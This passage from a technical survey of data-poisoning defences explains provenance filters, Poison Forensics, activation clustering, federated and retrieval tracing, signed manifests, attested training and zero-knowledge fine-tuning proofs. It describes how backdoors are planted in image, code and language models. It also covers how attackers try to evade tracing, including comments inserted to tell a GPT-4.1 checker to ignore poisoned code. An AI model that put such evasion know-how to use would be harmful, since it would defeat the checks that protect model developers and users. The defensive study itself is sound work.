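Choosing a different provenance feature might prevent some of this. In the 2018 paper's main example, a regulator uses sensors around factories to learn which emissions harm air quality. A factory manager can mislead the model by releasing a harmful chemical beside his sensors on days when the air is expected to be good. He can probably reach all the sensors at his own factory but none elsewhere. If the regulator segments the data by sensor, poisoned data from one of his sensors can hide poisoned data from another. If it segments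 by factory, both sensors are in the same segment, so the filter excludes them from the evaluation together.

### The test without any trusted data

Algorithm 2 had only a worked example in 2017, but the 2018 paper also tests it. Baracaldo and colleagues used the gradient attack on handwritten digits, with 8%, 17%, 25% or 33% of devices compromised, which matches one to four devices out of twelve.

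The filter improved accuracy when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25% it did no better than using no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues contradict this result elsewhere in the paper, where they write that the method still helps at 25%. They could not compare the filter with RONI, which needs trusted data, so they compared it only with perfect detection and with no defence.

Three poisoned devices out of twelve were therefore enough to make it useless, whereas the version with trusted data had still helped with seven out of ten. The two figures come from different attacks and datasets, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the trusted data contributed. Still, one would expect the filter to be weaker when the evaluation set also contains poison.

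### Conditions the simulations did not vary

Baracaldo and colleagues said they assumed that every simulated device was wholly honest or wholly compromised to simplify the analysis. A real attacker has a reason to mix good and poisoned data from the same device. If he controls camera 7, he can poison 20 of its 100 pictures and leave the other 80 alone. If the company then removes the camera's data, it loses 80 good pictures, which may cancel the benefit of removing the bad ones. Mixing also weakens his attack, because he has only 20 poisoned pictures instead of 100. Neither paper tests how these two effects trade off.

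The honest devices were also interchangeable, because the researchers made all the legitimate points in the same way before dividing them up. Real cameras record different scenes. Suppose only camera 8 faces the loading dock, and the trusted set has no pictures from there. Camera 8's data might make the classifier slightly worse on the trusted pictures but be essential for classifying pictures from the dock. The filter could then remove camera 8 because its data is unusual. Calibration might not prevent this, because it measures the effect of samples from the trusted set rather than samples from another honest camera.

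Finally, the provenance feature always matched the attack exactly, because the poison came from certain devices and the filter segmented the data by device. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest combining several features, such as device and firmware version, but this makes the segments smaller and their effects harder to distinguish from chance.

### Patents, software and independent tests

IBM's 2018 patent application, by Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues, replaces the original rule with one that has an adjustable margin, ε. It removes a segment only if

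accuracy without the segment − accuracy with the segment > ε

The company can set ε by calibration. The application also lists provenance features including a device's network address, its physical location and the person who labelled the data.

The published application contains two mistakes that could mislead anyone implementing it. Its version of Algorithm 2 repeats the 2017 misprint in the line that updates the evaluation set. Claim 4 reverses the test, treating a group as poisoned if the model trained on all the data performs better than the one trained without that group.

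IBM received two patents under the same title in 2023. The first, dated 27 June in Patent Leaderboard's list of Bryant Chen's patents, probably came from the 2018 application. IBM filed for the second in March and received it on 26 December, according to the patent record for Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues.

Intel applied for a patent on a different use of provenance. Sultana, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing Data Provenance to Defend Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a system for city traffic cameras that first discards any data without an authenticated record of origin. For the rest, it calculates four measures:

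| Measure | Provenance it needs |
| --- | --- |
| How trustworthy the source has been | device identifier |
| How fast the source sends data | time |
| How similar the source's data are over time | time |
| How similar they are to data from nearby sources | time and location |

An algorithm then looks for unusual combinations of these measures and removes the data behind them. Unlike IBM's filter, it doesn't require training a model with and without each source. Sultana and colleagues also suggest giving doubtful data less weight instead of discarding it. After training, a second component traces errors back to their sources.

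This approach could plausibly catch a camera with a photograph held in front of its lens, because the camera's pictures would hardly change and would differ from those of nearby cameras. A small backdoor trigger in a few pictures might affect none of the four measures. Sultana and colleagues simulated such an attack by altering four pixels in handwritten digits and adding a small square to colour photographs. They report that the attack worked, but give no figures for how much of the poison their filter removed.

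No independent replication of the 2017 or 2018 results appears to have been published by October 2026. The measured results for IBM's filter therefore come from its inventors, who tested it with SVMs and two attacks. According to the project page *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2018 paper won a best paper award at an IEEE conference, but nobody seems to have published a test of the filter on real devices with real provenance records.

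*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced activation clustering, a separate IBM method for detecting backdoors that needs neither provenance nor trusted data. The defender runs the training examples through the trained neural network and records its activations, the intermediate values it computes before giving an answer. She then checks whether the activations for each label form separate clusters. In one test, stop signs with a sticky note, falsely labelled as speed limits, formed a different cluster from the real speed-limit signs. The project page reports over 99% accuracy on two image datasets. IBM released the method in its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library for testing and defending machine-learning models.

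## Finding the source after a model misbehaves, from 2021

The 2017 filter removes a source only if the classifier becomes more accurate without it, so the filter can easily miss a source that plants a backdoor. Suppose an attacker who controls camera 7 adds a yellow umbrella to some pictures of people and labels those pictures "empty". The classifier learns to answer "empty" whenever a picture contains the umbrella, but none of the company's 300 trusted pictures contains one. The classifier labels 264 of the trusted pictures correctly whether or not it trains on camera 7's data, so the filter keeps camera 7.

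Real backdoors can be just as hard to notice. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) poisoned classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images. With a backdoor trigger in 10% of the training images, accuracy on clean images was 92.9%. With a different attack that poisoned only 0.01% of the training images, accuracy was 93.0%. The two attacks used different training procedures, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

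For this reason, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the 2017 filter doesn't apply to backdoors. Three of the filter's four inventors co-wrote the paper. Its alternative, activation clustering, groups examples by the network's internal activations and needs no provenance data.

The clustering step always splits each label's examples into two groups, even if all are clean. To check whether one group is poisoned, Chen and colleagues train a new model without it and use that model to classify the group. The new model mostly gives clean examples the label they already had but gives poisoned ones mostly their true label, so a stop sign the attacker had labelled as a speed limit is classified as a stop sign. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% poison, detection accuracy fell from 99.97% to 58.6%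 when they clustered the raw images instead of the activations.

Later attacks were harder to detect. Shan and colleagues cite earlier work in which activation clustering missed two backdoors, one triggered by glasses in face recognition and one in a malware detector.

### Working back from one wrong answer

Poison Forensics starts after an attack has succeeded. Like BackTracker, it works backward from one piece of damage, here an input that the model misclassified.

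Shan and colleagues first tried influence functions, which score each training example separately. On CIFAR-10, both precision (the share of flagged examples that were really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

They concluded that poison works as a group, and that it is easier to clear large groups of innocent examples than to score examples individually. Their method has five steps:

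1. For each training example, calculate how the settings in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to "forget" it, meaning that it gives every label the same probability.
2. Split the examples still under suspicion into two clusters, putting those with similar changes together.
3. Make a copy of the model approximately unlearn one cluster. This means training it further to give every label equal probability on that cluster, while keeping its answers correct on all the other training data.
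4. Test the copy on the attacker's input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, clear the cluster.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster can be split off or cleared. The examples left over are the suspected poison.

The condition in step 4 is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where x is the attacker's input, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the copy without the cluster. The loss ℓ is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, so a lower loss means more confidence in it. Removing innocent examples usually increases that confidence, because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data.

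For a backdoor on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 (98%) after the copy unlearned an innocent cluster, but rose to 6.91 (0.1%) after it unlearned a poisoned one. The method needed three or four rounds for backdoors like this one, and about eleven for a clean-label attack on the same dataset.

A wrong answer may also be an ordinary mistake or come from an attacker who altered only the input. In these cases, Shan and colleagues expect that unlearning either cluster will disturb the wrong answer, so the first round rules out neither cluster and the search ends. For each of five datasets, they tested the method on 100 examples from each of four such attacks and on 100 ordinary mistakes. It mistook none of them for poisoning.

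### Results on six attacks

The tests covered six attacks, some on more than one dataset. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew make tiny changes to correctly labelled training images so that the model misclassifies one particular image without a trigger. The other four plant backdoors. Each row in the table is an average over 1,000 wrong answers.

| Attack | Training data | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
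| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace, 2.6 million faces | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Glasses as trigger | Wenger Face, 762 faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
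| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER, 600,000 programs | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These are strong results, especially for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, where 0.01% is only five images. When Shan and colleagues adapted existing defences for tracing, those defences did much worse on the harder attacks. Spectral Signature, which flags statistical outliers in the network's internal representations, had 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall on the malware backdoor.

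A method with high precision can still flag many clean examples. In the ImageNet backdoor test, about 128,000 images were poisoned, and at 99.1% precision, the method also flagged about 1,150 clean ones.

The method's inventors ran these tests, and other researchers have since found weaknesses. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that Poison Forensics performs worse when the training data contain many more examples of some labels than others.

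### Attackers who know about the search

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how the search worked and could read all the training data. These attackers could move the poison closer to clean data, add harmless "helper" images between the two, or split the poison into two distinct groups. For each countermeasure, the table gives one of the stronger versions that still let the attack work some of the time.

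| Countermeasure | Attack | Attack success without → with it | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move poison closer to clean data | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86% → 9% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Add 10 helper images | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86% → 13% | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Add 10,000 helper images | Trojan, VGGFace | 99.8% → 21% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Split poison into two groups | Trojan, VGGFace | 99.8% → 97% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

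Disguising the poison mostly ruined the attack before it hid the poison from the search. Splitting the poison into two groups hardly weakened the attack, but the groups didn't move far enough apart to avoid detection. A fourth countermeasure, putting two triggers in the same input, also failed, and precision and recall stayed above 98.4%.

The paper slightly overstates how well the search held up. It reports that the most effective countermeasure reduced precision and recall by less than 4%, but adding 10,000 helper images reduced precision by 5.7 percentage points, from 99.8% to 94.1%. Even so, 94% precision is high against an attack designed to defeat the method.

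### From flagged examples to a supplier

Poison Forensics identifies suspicious examples, but an investigator still needs provenance records to find out who supplied them. Shan and colleagues propose combining the two but don't test it. They note that this requires accurate records that an attacker can't easily alter, and leave open how to ensure this.

Suppose the camera company has bought 10,000 training pictures from three suppliers. A burglar carrying a yellow umbrella walks past a camera, and the classifier labels the picture "empty". The company runs the search on that picture, gets 100 suspicious training examples, and looks up who supplied each one.

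| Supplier | Pictures supplied | Pictures flagged | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6,000 | 2 | 0.03% |
| B | 3,000 | 1 | 0.03% |
| C | 1,000 | 97 | 9.7% |

The share of a supplier's pictures that are flagged matters more than the count, because a large supplier will have a few flagged by mistake. Here A and B have the same low rate, and an employee finds no umbrella in their three flagged pictures, while all 97 from C show one. The records for those 97 pictures show that they came through the same upload account, c-14, within two days.

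The company now traces forward from that account and finds that it uploaded 250 pictures in total. The 153 that the search didn't flag may still be poisoned. The search may have missed a few umbrella pictures, and it may also have missed pictures with a different trigger, because it was only for the cause of the original wrong answer. The company should hold back all 153 until somebody has checked them. The trace also shows that a second classifier, for the loading dock, was trained on 40 of the 250 pictures, so the company has to test that one too.

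Grouping by supplier could also miss the cause. If 60 of the 100 flagged pictures had come from A, 30 from B and 10 from C, no supplier would have stood out. But the records might show that all 100 had gone through the company's own resizing server on the same night, which would suggest somebody had broken into it.

None of this proves that supplier C is guilty, since somebody may have stolen the password to c-14. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker designs an input so that the search leads to an innocent supplier. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they recommend that a person confirm the result before anybody acts on it.

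### Repairing the model

Deleting the pictures from c-14 doesn't change the classifier, which has already learned from them. The most thorough repair is to retrain it from scratch on the remaining 9,750 pictures. The deleted pictures have no effect on the new model, but it may still learn the backdoor from poisoned pictures that nobody found.

A few missed examples could matter, since Bullseye Polytope usually succeeded with five images out of 50,000. When Shan and colleagues repeated the glasses attack without the poisoned images that the search had missed, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned images at random. The missed images therefore contributed little, but the rest of the poison was still in the training data, so the test doesn't show whether they could sustain a backdoor on their own. The paper doesn't include a test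 of a repaired model.

Retraining a large model can also take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues instead corrected the labels of the poisoned examples and continued training the existing model on them. For handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the whole dataset. With a third of the training data poisoned, the error rate on a mixture of clean and poisoned test images had been 31–35%, depending on the digit, and the repair reduced it to 1.6% or less. The repair requires knowing the correct labels, and it would not work for clean-label attacks, which involve no wrong labels.

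Approximate unlearning, used in step 3 of the search, is another way to avoid retraining. Some methods provably remove an example's influence, but Shan and colleagues say that these require a lot of computation and quickly get worse as the number of examples grows. Their own version requires less computation but has no such guarantee, and they used it only to test clusters.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) found in *UTrace* that a model repaired this way differs significantly from one never trained on the data, and that attackers can exploit the difference. A company can check that its repaired classifier now labels umbrella pictures correctly, but it can't tell whether other effects of the poison remain.

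### Tracing participants instead of examples

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The server has no training examples to cluster, but it can match each change to the client that sent it.

The method developed by Jia and colleagues, FLForensics, uses this information. During training, the server keeps copies of the shared model and the clients' changes from selected rounds. When somebody later finds a misclassified input x with wrong answer y, the server gives each client i the score

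sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ

Here wₜ is the shared model in round t, gᵢ,ₜ is the change sent by client i, αₜ is the size of the training step, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which points in the direction the loss rises fastest. A large positive score means the client's changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

An honest client can also get a high score. Suppose three shops train the camera classifier together, and one mostly films a quiet storeroom. Nearly all its pictures are correctly labelled "empty", so its changes push the model towards "empty" for any picture, including the burglar's. To tell this shop from a malicious one, the server calculates a second score using a randomly generated picture in place of x. The storeroom shop scores high on both, while a malicious shop scores high on the burglar's picture but low on the random one. FLForensics then clusters the clients by their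 two scores.

Jia and colleagues prove that the method separates honest from malicious clients under certain assumptions. They report that it accurately traced attackers on five datasets, including attackers who tried to evade it.

UTrace is for data owners, such as hospitals, who train a model through encrypted computation that keeps their data private. An earlier system, Camel, made the model unlearn each owner's data in turn and checked whether the wrong answer disappeared. Rose and colleagues show that this approach can fail completely if just two owners hold copies of the same poison. The 2017 filter can likewise fail when several devices supply similar poison.

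UTrace instead compares how the misclassified input and each of an owner's examples would change the model. It bases the owner's score on the most relevant examples, so that averaging over all of them doesn't hide a few poisoned ones. Rose and colleagues report that it works against ten attacks, including some where the poisoned examples are spread across several owners.

### Tracing poison in language models

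Language models learn from far more text than an investigator could check. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches a model's entire training data, trillions of words and word fragments, for passages that match the model's output word for word. A match shows that a passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the output. A poisoned document may also cause harmful output without containing the same words.

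In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to tag each response with the name of the dataset responsible for it. Developers can then make the model refuse to give answers based on a particular dataset, without retraining it. The researchers report that the tags are accurate, but each tag is the model's prediction, not a record of which dataset produced the response.

Other recent tools trace poisoned documents in the collections a language model searches while answering. They include RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and TRACE, from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026). Repair is much simpler here because the model has not learned from the documents, so deleting the poisoned ones is enough.

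The strongest published results on poisoned training data for language models come from Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. Their tool, CodeTracer, deals with models that suggest the next lines of a program. An attacker publishes code with a hidden trigger, and a model trained on it suggests insecure code whenever the trigger appears. After a user reports such a suggestion, CodeTracer works in three stages:

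1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1, describes what makes the suggestion insecure and extracts the harmful part.
2. A search program finds the 500 training files with the most similar code.
3. GPT-4.1 reads each of these files and judges whether it contains the same insecure behaviour.

Gao and colleagues trained models on 80,000 clean files plus 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack, which needs several variants of each file). They tried eight attacks with three kinds of insecure code, and also ran Poison Forensics on the same data.

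| Tool | Poisoned files missed | Clean files wrongly flagged, out of 80,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeTracer | 0–3% | 25–72 |
| Poison Forensics | 17–89% | 68–330 |

Poison Forensics did far worse on code than in its inventors' tests on images and malware. Gao and colleagues attribute this to attackers making the poisoned code resemble ordinary code, so that it doesn't form a separate cluster.

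The attacks succeeded 17% to 89% of the time before the investigation, and at most 3% of the time after the files CodeTracer found were removed from the training data. A trace took under 50 seconds and cost about $0.33. CodeTracer also did well against attackers who padded the harmful code with irrelevant code or added comments telling GPT-4.1 to ignore it. The attacked models were from the CodeGen family, published in 2023, so the results may not carry over to newer models.

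CodeTracer is less reliable for assigning blame. In the attacks with 20 poisoned files, only about 22% to 44% of the files it flagged were poisoned. Gao and colleagues still report a false positive rate of 0.00, because even 72 clean files flagged by mistake are a tiny share of 80,000. The third stage may explain the mistakes, since it looks for the same insecure behaviour, and an honest programmer can write insecure code by accident.

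Deleting 72 extra files from a set of 80,000 does little harm, but accusing the people who wrote them could be harmful. Provenance records might help to separate an attacker's files from honest mistakes, because the attacker's files would probably come from a few accounts or repositories, while the mistakes would come from many.

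## Signed records for the whole training process, 2021 to 2026

IBM's filter, Poison Forensics and CodeTracer all try to tell harmful training data from harmless data. From 2021, other researchers worked on the narrower problem of proving that the files a company trains on are the ones their creators released. Comparing two hashes settles this, whereas a statistical detector misses some poison and flags some clean data. But a matching hash shows only that nobody changed the file, and an authentic record can still describe false data.

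### Manifests for data, software and models

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a Microsoft system for protecting everything that goes into a model. VAMP is adapted from AMP, which Project Origin uses to protect published images and videos against alteration. Project Origin is an alliance of the BBC, CBC, Microsoft and the New York Times.

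The central part of VAMP is the manifest, a signed file that ties metadata to a dataset, program or model by cryptographic hashes. Suppose supplier A sells the camera company 1,000 labelled pictures in a file called pictures.bin. The process runs as follows:

1. The supplier hashes the pictures and labels and writes the hashes into a manifest, together with an identifier for the dataset and pointers to any datasets it came from.
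2. The supplier signs the manifest with its private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds which key, has already confirmed that this key belongs to supplier A.
3. The supplier puts the manifest inside the dataset file, saves it alongside as pictures.bin.man, or uploads it to VAMP's database. After an upload, the service also writes the manifest or its hash to a ledger and returns a receipt.
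4. The makers of the training software do the same for their source code, packages and containers (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run).
5. Before training, the company checks every signature, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifests. It trains only if they all match.
6. The company then signs a manifest for the finished classifier, with pointers back to the manifests of the data and software it used.
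7. A shop that buys the classifier checks the classifier's manifest before running it.

The pointers form a provenance graph. If the company later fine-tunes its classifier (trains it further on a smaller set of new examples), the new model's manifest points to the old one. An investigator can follow these pointers from any model back to its original datasets.

A single hash of the whole file is enough for a small dataset. For a large one, the supplier can divide the file into chunks and hash each separately, so that several processors can check them at once. If the file has been altered, the separate hashes also show roughly where, which a single hash cannot.

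Neural networks complicate this because they usually learn from small batches of examples in a shuffled order. A company may want to check each batch as it loads, in case somebody alters the file during a long training run. Stokes and colleagues let the manifest list each batch's starting position, length and expected hash, but the supplier has to know the batch size in advance. With 64 pictures per batch, the 1,000 pictures need 16 hashes. If the company might use batches of 32 instead, the supplier has to add another 32 hashes.

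The ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived, so supplier A can't write a replacement manifest next year and pretend it came first. A signature alone can't prevent this because its date comes from the signer's computer, whose clock may be wrong or deliberately set wrong.

### What VAMP takes for granted

Stokes and colleagues assume that all of the following are secure:

- every computer's operating system
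- the VAMP service, its database of manifests and its software tools
- the ledger and the protected hardware it runs on
- the certificate authorities and the hash algorithms

They argue that this is reasonable because the designers of such systems put security first, whereas datasets circulate in many copies and rarely have more than an outdated type of hash on a website to check them against. The first assumption is still a strong one, because an intruder who takes over the kernel of the company's training machine could change the pictures after the check in step 5.

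They built VAMP as a web service on Microsoft's Azure cloud but did not test it against any poisoning attack. They cite earlier measurements of AMP on long videos for the ledger's speed. The case for VAMP therefore rests on the known properties of hashes and signatures. These properties support the claim that VAMP exposes altered files, but not the broader claim in the paper's title, because an attacker can also poison data before anyone signs them.

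### Attesting each step of training

A company that rents computers for training can't assume they are secure. The computers' operator might poison the data while preparing it, or skip part of the training to save money. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system from Intel Labs for this case, covering data processing, training, evaluation and deployment.

Atlas runs each stage inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the computer can't read or change. The prototype uses Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. The processor measures the firmware and software that have started inside this area, and an outsider can compare the measurements with the expected ones. At each stage, a program called the attestation client does the following:

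1. It hashes every input and asks a verification service whether the hash matches the known good value.
2. It checks that the protected area is running the expected software.
3. It records what happens to the inputs. In data processing, these are the changes to the dataset, and in training, the changes to the model's weights (the numbers it learns) and settings.
4. It hashes the outputs and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the protected area.
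5. It includes the hash of the signed record for each input, so that the records form a chain from the raw data to the deployed model.

The client writes the records as manifests in the format of C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of images and video. It sends them to a public log based on Rekor, which is part of Sigstore, a project that software developers use to sign their releases.

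The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains at the top. Changing any entry changes the top hash. Proving that an entry is in the tree takes one hash per level, or ten hashes for 1,000 entries.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of writing the manifests. The time to verify a model grew in proportion to its size, and storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They call these measurements preliminary.

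Spoczynski and colleagues did not stage an attack on Atlas, and argue for its security from the design. They assume that the verifiers and the log can be trusted and that the hardware has no known weaknesses. They exclude physical attacks and attacks that extract secrets through side effects such as timing. The prototype also can't fully verify graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models. Atlas protects data on the way to these processors, and the researchers expect newer hardware to protect the computation itself.

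Somebody also has to decide that a dataset is good before adding its hash to the log as the "known good value" in step 1. If the dataset already contains a backdoor at that point, Atlas will accept the poisoned version and reject every other version, including a clean one.

### Proving that a model came from declared data

With Atlas, an outsider has to trust the chip that signs the record. A 2025 proposal for verifiable fine-tuning instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The trainer proves that a released model resulted from the starting model, dataset and rules declared beforehand, without showing anyone the data.

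The proposal is mainly for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a language model cheaply. LoRA leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

y = (W + BA)x

where x is the input to that part of the model and y the output. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two small tables together contain 65,536. The proof only has to cover updates to those.

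Before training, the trainer publishes three hashes. The first is of the starting model, and the second is of a policy that lists the permitted sources and licences, the training settings and any limits on how often the model may see certain kinds of data. The third is the top of a Merkle tree with one leaf for each example:

leafᵢ = H(xᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ metaᵢ)

where xᵢ is the example, yᵢ its label or desired answer, and metaᵢ its source, licence and preparation. As before, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the pieces.

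For each training step, the trainer proves that every example in the batch belongs to this tree and that the update follows the declared rules within a small rounding error. Software then combines the proofs for all steps into one. A hospital could fine-tune a model on private records this way and prove that at most 5% of the examples in each pass were medical, without revealing which ones it used.

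The designers report these costs for rank 8 and texts of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), using a server with two to four graphics processors for the proving:

| Task | Reported cost |
| --- | --- |
| Prove one training step | 16.8 seconds, 23.6 GB of memory |
| Combine 10,000 step proofs | 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors |
| Store the final proof | 4.1 MB |
| Check the final proof on a laptop | 0.18 seconds |

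Proving therefore takes much longer than checking, which is almost instant. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours at 16.8 seconds each, although several machines can share the work. Doubling the length of the texts raises the time per step to 40 seconds.

These figures are much better than earlier ones. *vTune* describes a less computationally demanding way to check whether a provider fine-tuned a model, which uses a harmless backdoor planted in the data. Citing work from 2024, it estimates that zero-knowledge proofs take roughly 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Restricting the proof to LoRA should explain part of the improvement. But the newer figures are not all consistent. The main training set has 200,000 examples, which makes 3,125 steps per pass in batches of 64, yet the certificate for one pass covers 10,000 steps. It would be unwise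 to budget around these figures until another group has reproduced them.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also applies similar proofs to LoRA fine-tuning. The proofs in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) instead show that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only within a set limit, for example on the size of the change or the number of weights affected. This could expose a provider who claims to have made a small update but has overwritten much of the model. It would not rule out a backdoor that fits within the limit.

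### One altered file and one signed backdoor

Suppose the camera company receives two files, each with a signed manifest. Supplier A's pictures are clean when A signs them, but an intruder later breaks into the company's storage and changes 20 labels from "person" to "empty". Supplier C is dishonest. It adds pictures of people with yellow umbrellas, labels them "empty", then signs the file under its real name.

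Assume that the company uses all the protections described so far, including a zero-knowledge proof that works for its classifier.

| Check | Supplier A's file | Supplier C's file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the signature on the manifest valid? | yes | yes |
| Do the pictures and labels match the hashes? | **no** | yes |
| Did the approved software run on this file? | training never starts | yes |
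| Does the proof tie the model to this file? | training never starts | yes |
| Result | company rejects the file | classifier learns the backdoor |

The intruder could write a new manifest for supplier A's file, but he can't sign it as A without A's private key. If he signs it with his own key, the signature will be mathematically valid, so the company must also check that the key belongs to A. He would do better to break into A's computer and poison the file before A signs it. A would then unknowingly sign the poisoned file, and every check would pass.

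Supplier C's file passes because all the records are true, so adding more signatures or a stronger proof would not change the result.

The records become useful against C once somebody notices the umbrella. C signed hashes that cover the umbrella pictures, so it can't plausibly blame a later intruder, although it could still claim that somebody stole its key. The company can also search for every other model whose manifest points to C's file.

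### Signed sources as labels for a filter

Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that each data point would reach IBM's filter with an unforgeable label for its source. Signed manifests could supply these labels. Stokes and colleagues cite both of the IBM team's papers, but they present VAMP as a different approach and don't combine it with the filter.

To combine them, the company would discard any file that fails the signature or hash check. It would then read the source of each remaining picture from the manifests, group the pictures by source, and train with and without each group as before. If the filter removes a group, the company would sign a manifest linking the reduced dataset to the original. An auditor could then see what the company removed and repeat the test.

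This works only if the manifests are detailed enough. Suppose supplier B collects pictures from ten cameras, puts them in one file and signs it. The only source the company can verify is supplier B. To test each camera separately, the company would need either ten camera-level manifests that B's manifest points to, or a source recorded for each picture. The verifiable fine-tuning proposal records each example's source in a leaf of its Merkle tree. But B fills in that field itself, so if the cameras don't sign their own pictures, B could list the poison from one camera under all ten.

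A certificate also doesn't show that two signers are independent. If supplier C registers five companies and gets a certificate for each, it can split its poisoned data among five apparently separate sources, a case in which the IBM filter is weak.

### What official texts require

The most detailed official advice on signed training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is not legally binding. CISA announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

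The agencies recommend much of what VAMP and Atlas do:

- Keep provenance in a signed database that allows additions but no changes to earlier entries.
- Hash the data to detect alterations in storage or transit.
- Sign the original data, and have each person who later changes them sign the new version.
- Store a permanently cropped or resized picture as a new entry that documents the change.
- Process data in secure enclaves, which are protected areas like the one Atlas uses.
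- Check the database's certificate whenever a training run uses it. If the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.

They also suggest hashes for datasets that consist of links to web pages, where the content behind a link can change.

The agencies advise checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before signing it on arrival, and looking for anomalies before training, rather than treating a signature as proof that the data are clean. They also advise companies to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. An honest supplier could still certify a file with a backdoor that nobody has found yet, and supplier C would lie.

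Companies that want to follow this advice for models may have to build some of the tools. Spoczynski and colleagues found little support for automatically creating and checking C2PA manifests for models, so they wrote their own library of about 2,300 lines of code. They also noted in 2025 that developers fine-tuning models were beginning to use SLSA, an existing framework for recording how software was built.

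Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage their training, validation and test data. This management must cover where the data came from and how providers collected, labelled and cleaned it. The data must also be as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Signatures can't meet that last requirement, because supplier C's false labels are errors even if C signed them.

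Article 15(5) requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to poison training data or the pre-trained components they build on. Neither article requires hashes, signatures or a public log, so a provider could document its sources in a spreadsheet and use other means against poisoning.

These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as the hiring software, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

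## Provenance and poisoning in data scraped from the web, 2023 to 2026

The camera company knows its suppliers, so it can ask them to sign what they deliver. A company that trains a language model usually can't, because most of its text comes from websites whose owners have no dealings with it. Programs called crawlers fetch the pages automatically. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages each month, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies propaganda online.)

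A crawled page comes with a much thinner record than the camera company's pictures:

| Question | Camera picture | Crawled page |
| --- | --- | --- |
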